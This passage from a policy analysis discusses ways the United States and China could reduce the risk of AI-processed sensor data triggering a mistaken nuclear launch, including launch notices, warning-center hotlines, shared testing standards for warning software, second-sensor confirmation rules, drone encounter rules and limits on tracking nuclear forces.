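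The promise of a three-way dialogue is the newer part of the Shenzhen declaration. The line about nuclear war repeats words from the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which the three countries issued with Britain and France. Those five countries also have their own forum. Britain became its chair in September 2025 and had reported two meetings by the following April, on subjects that included nuclear doctrines and practical ways to reduce risk, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

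Elsewhere at the summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for human control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trade disputes could get in the way of an agreement. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes unresolved arguments over AI chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports new US restrictions on the chips.

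As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI dialogue has met or that the militaries have signed their memorandum. The United States and China have one planned forum for AI and another for nuclear risk, but they have not announced that either will cover missile warning software.

### Notice of missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and to specify the launch and impact areas. China and Russia have had a similar agreement since 2009. The United States and China have no such standing agreement, although China gave the United States some notice of its missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

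A launch notice gives warning crews a harmless explanation before the rocket leaves the ground. It also makes launches without notice look more suspicious. Suppose one in 10,000 detected launches is an attack, the rest are tests or space launches, and the other country gives notice of 99 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 launches, about 100 harmless ones would then come without notice, along with the one attack. The chance that an unannounced launch is an attack would be about 1 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the country never gave notice.

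If launch notices usually arrived, crews would come to expect them, and a forgotten or undelivered notice could become more dangerous. Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket never reached the Russian radar crews, so notices should go directly to warning centers in a form their software can read. Crews should also treat a notice as covering only the launch it describes, because an attacker could announce one test and then fire many missiles.

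Both countries could check compliance with an agreement to announce launches, because their satellites would detect any large rocket the other had failed to announce. The notices could also supply correct labels for training classifiers, but each side could use them to prepare its sensors to record the other's launches. China might not want to give the United States that help, since the recordings could improve US missile defenses. The US Navy might not want to reveal where a submarine was about to test a missile. But both sides could announce a large area rather than an exact location, and China has already accepted similar terms with Russia.

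### A hotline for disputed warnings

During an alarm, each government would want to ask the other whether it had fired. A denial alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker would deny it too. An answer would be more useful if it included something the other side could check, such as the time and place of a space launch.

Suppose a government with an innocent explanation could supply checkable details within five minutes 60 percent of the time, and an attacker could fake them 20 percent of the time. If an alarm had a 9 percent chance of being real, receiving such details would lower the chance to about 3 percent. Silence would raise it to about 17 percent, so a hotline that nobody answers can make a crisis worse.

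Crisis links between the United States and China have a discouraging record. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Commentary on the website China-US Focus cites this record in describing an AI incident hotline as of "questionable value." US officials attribute some of the problem to Chinese officers needing permission to speak. Some Chinese analysts object that crisis links encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

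A call between presidents would also be slow. In Blair's account of a Russian attack, a US president has about eight minutes for the briefing and the decision. Duty officers at US and Chinese warning centers could start talking sooner, especially if they practiced with routine messages. The United States and Russia tried something similar around New Year 2000, when their officers worked side by side in Colorado in case computers misread the date. The two presidents agreed that year to open a permanent center in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

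The planned AI incident channel may not cover missile alarms. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel for malfunctions, theft and loss of control, and other arrangements for clearly hostile acts by a state. During a missile alarm, however, nobody would know yet whether the cause was a malfunction or an attack. The proposed military memorandum would be a better place to cover such alarms, provided the two sides agreed in advance who would answer and how quickly.

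Routine tests would show whether the line worked and how long each side took to answer, but not whether either side would answer honestly in a war. Washington might worry that China would use a call to delay a U.S. response. Both militaries might hesitate to describe what their sensors had detected, since that would also suggest what they had missed.

### Shared testing standards

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described covers advanced general-purpose models, not small classifiers that examine infrared images. The two countries could agree on a separate standard for warning software without exchanging code. The standard might require developers to report false alarms per month instead of overall accuracy, test with missing or jammed sensors, and run new software alongside the old system for a year before crews rely on it.

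The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who warns that the other side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The expert calls a broad cooperation framework "unrealistic" and favors narrower work, such as joint or parallel exercises and exchanges on safety evaluation. In a joint exercise, officers from both countries could consider the same fictional alarm and compare what evidence each side would want before reporting it as real.

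Neither side could confirm that the other had applied a testing standard, but both would still have a reason to apply it, because neither wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations and undergo independent audits. Foreign auditors would learn about weaknesses in the software, so states would more readily accept auditors from their own country, though these would reassure the other side less. Kimball also suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would be easier to specify for software that sends orders than for software that gives a leader misleading information.

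The same testing methods could also improve software that finds mobile launchers, so US officials might object to helping China with them. A 1999 US law also restricts contacts that could expose nuclear, surveillance or space operations to China's military. Talks about general methods might comply with it, but lawyers would probably have to approve each exchange. China publishes less about its systems and might suspect that American questions were meant to gather intelligence.

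### Confirmation by a separate sensor

A stronger rule would forbid launching on warning until a second sensor, with software that does not use machine learning, had also detected the attack. The second sensor would need its own computers and communications to avoid shared errors.

On Blair's schedule, radar evidence arrives between minutes 10 and 15. The president could still decide by minute 17, but would have little time to consider the evidence. If a submarine missile took 15 minutes to arrive, confirmation might come too late for any launch on warning. A country whose other forces would survive would then lose some missiles but could still retaliate.

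The rule would also have to cover what happens if someone destroys the second sensor. If its loss counted as confirmation, a conventional attack on a radar could help trigger a nuclear launch. If its loss blocked any launch, an attacker would have more reason to destroy it first. A sensible version would treat the loss as grounds for protecting leaders and dispersing forces, but not as evidence of incoming missiles.

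Neither country could verify the other's compliance, since operators could bypass the rule with a software change. Both might also refuse to announce the details, because an opponent could use them to plan an attack. But either could adopt the rule in secret and still make a mistaken launch less likely. Publicly, they could promise only that no launch will rest on AI-processed data alone. That promise would go further than the Biden-Xi statement because it restricts the evidence for a launch as well as the decision.

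### Incidents involving autonomous systems

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The United States and China signed a nonbinding memorandum on similar encounters in 2014. A new agreement could also cover drones. It could set minimum distances and recognition signals, require uncrewed vessels to move away if they lost contact with their operators, and establish how each side would return any of the other's vessels it recovered.

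This need has already arisen. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an underwater drone that a US survey ship was about to recover off the Philippines, and returned it five days later. A similar dispute could be more serious if China believed the drone was following a missile submarine.

Such rules would be easier to check than most limits on AI because they would govern behavior. Each navy could record how close a drone came, regardless of whether a person or a program was steering it. The rules would not prevent a false missile alarm, but they could make a shooting incident less likely, and so reduce the risk of the kind of crisis in which a false alarm is most dangerous.

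Beijing might refuse rules for close encounters because agreeing to them could seem to accept US surveillance near its coast. Washington would resist minimum distances large enough to keep its ships and drones out of international waters. Both might agree to rules for collisions and lost drones without settling the dispute over surveillance.

### Limits on tracking nuclear forces

A limit on tracking would address China's main fear. The United States could promise not to follow Chinese missile submarines in an agreed area, keep drones away from missile bases, or forgo the continuous radar coverage it would need to follow launchers. In return, it might ask China to keep nuclear missiles separate from conventional ones, or to limit its silos.

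China could count the satellites and perhaps detect the drones, but it could not check the software. Agreeing on a submarine sanctuary would also reveal to the US Navy roughly where to look if the United States broke its promise, so China might prefer to keep its patrol areas secret.

Arms control has usually depended on letting each side observe the other's weapons. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side to ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open for satellites to photograph. A limit on tracking would therefore have to allow enough observation to count launchers but not enough to follow them. Occasional images of bases might be enough for counting, while following launchers requires new images every few minutes. A treaty could in principle set a limit between the two, but commercial satellites and rapid software changes would make it hard to enforce.

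The United States would probably refuse to stop tracking Chinese launchers, because it wants to find conventional ones in the Pacific and might want to destroy nuclear ones before they fired. China would have little to offer in exchange, since the United States has no comparable launchers for it to stop tracking.

The European Leadership Network, a security research group, proposes a halt to high-risk AI models in nuclear command systems until governments agree on a framework for assessing the risks. For less risky models, it would have officials discuss human control while outside experts work on practical methods of oversight. This plan is more realistic than an early limit on tracking, but governments would still have to agree on which models are high-risk. Washington may see a classifier that finds launchers as an ordinary intelligence tool, while Beijing may see it as a threat to China's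 deterrent.

### What each country can do alone

China can make its forces harder to destroy without US permission. Quieter submarines, better decoys and communications that can survive an attack would reduce its need to fire quickly. These measures are less alarming than adding missiles, because they make retaliation more certain without increasing the number of warheads China could use in a first strike. But they cost money, and any that hide more launchers make it harder for the United States to count China's force.

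Either country could also give up launch on warning. The United States would risk losing many of its silo-based missiles in a first strike, but its submarines at sea would survive. China would risk losing the missiles in its new silos and have to rely on mobile launchers and submarines. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Critics answer that giving up launch on warning would make an attack on the silos more attractive. This objection is stronger for China as long as its submarines remain less dependable than American ones.

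Unilateral steps are quicker than treaties and do not expose software to foreign inspectors, but some of the problem still depends on the other government. More survivable Chinese forces would give Beijing less reason to launch early, yet they could lead Washington to spend more on tracking. If the United States gave up launch on warning, China would face less risk from an American false alarm but no less risk from American tracking. Unlike either of these steps, a hotline works only if both governments use it.

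### Whether unverified restraint is worth anything

Skeptics object that governments have no reason to believe promises about software they cannot inspect. China-US Focus notes that even matching statements by both governments would be hard to verify and enforce. A promise could also do harm if one country relaxed its precautions and the other secretly did not.

This is a strong objection to a limit on tracking, because a country that complied would give up a military advantage and might get nothing in return. The objection is much weaker against measures that reduce a country's own mistakes. Suppose each country has a 2 in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, and a confirmation rule would cut that in half. The combined chance falls from about 4 in 10,000 to 3 if one country adopts the rule, and to 2 if both do. The first country benefits even if the second never adopts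 the rule, so it doesn't need to trust the second to do so.

Launch notifications also partly avoid the problem, because satellites can check them. Other promises become more believable when a government changes something that outsiders can observe. No one can verify China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but China's practice of storing warheads away from its missiles has made the promise more plausible. If China begins to keep warheads on the missiles in its silos, American officials will have less reason to believe the promise.

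In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from ships, and would take its bombers off alert. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The two governments had negotiated no treaty or inspections, and US officials later accused Russia of not carrying out all its promises. But thousands of weapons were withdrawn from deployment, and the US government had judged its own cuts worth making whatever the Soviet Union did.
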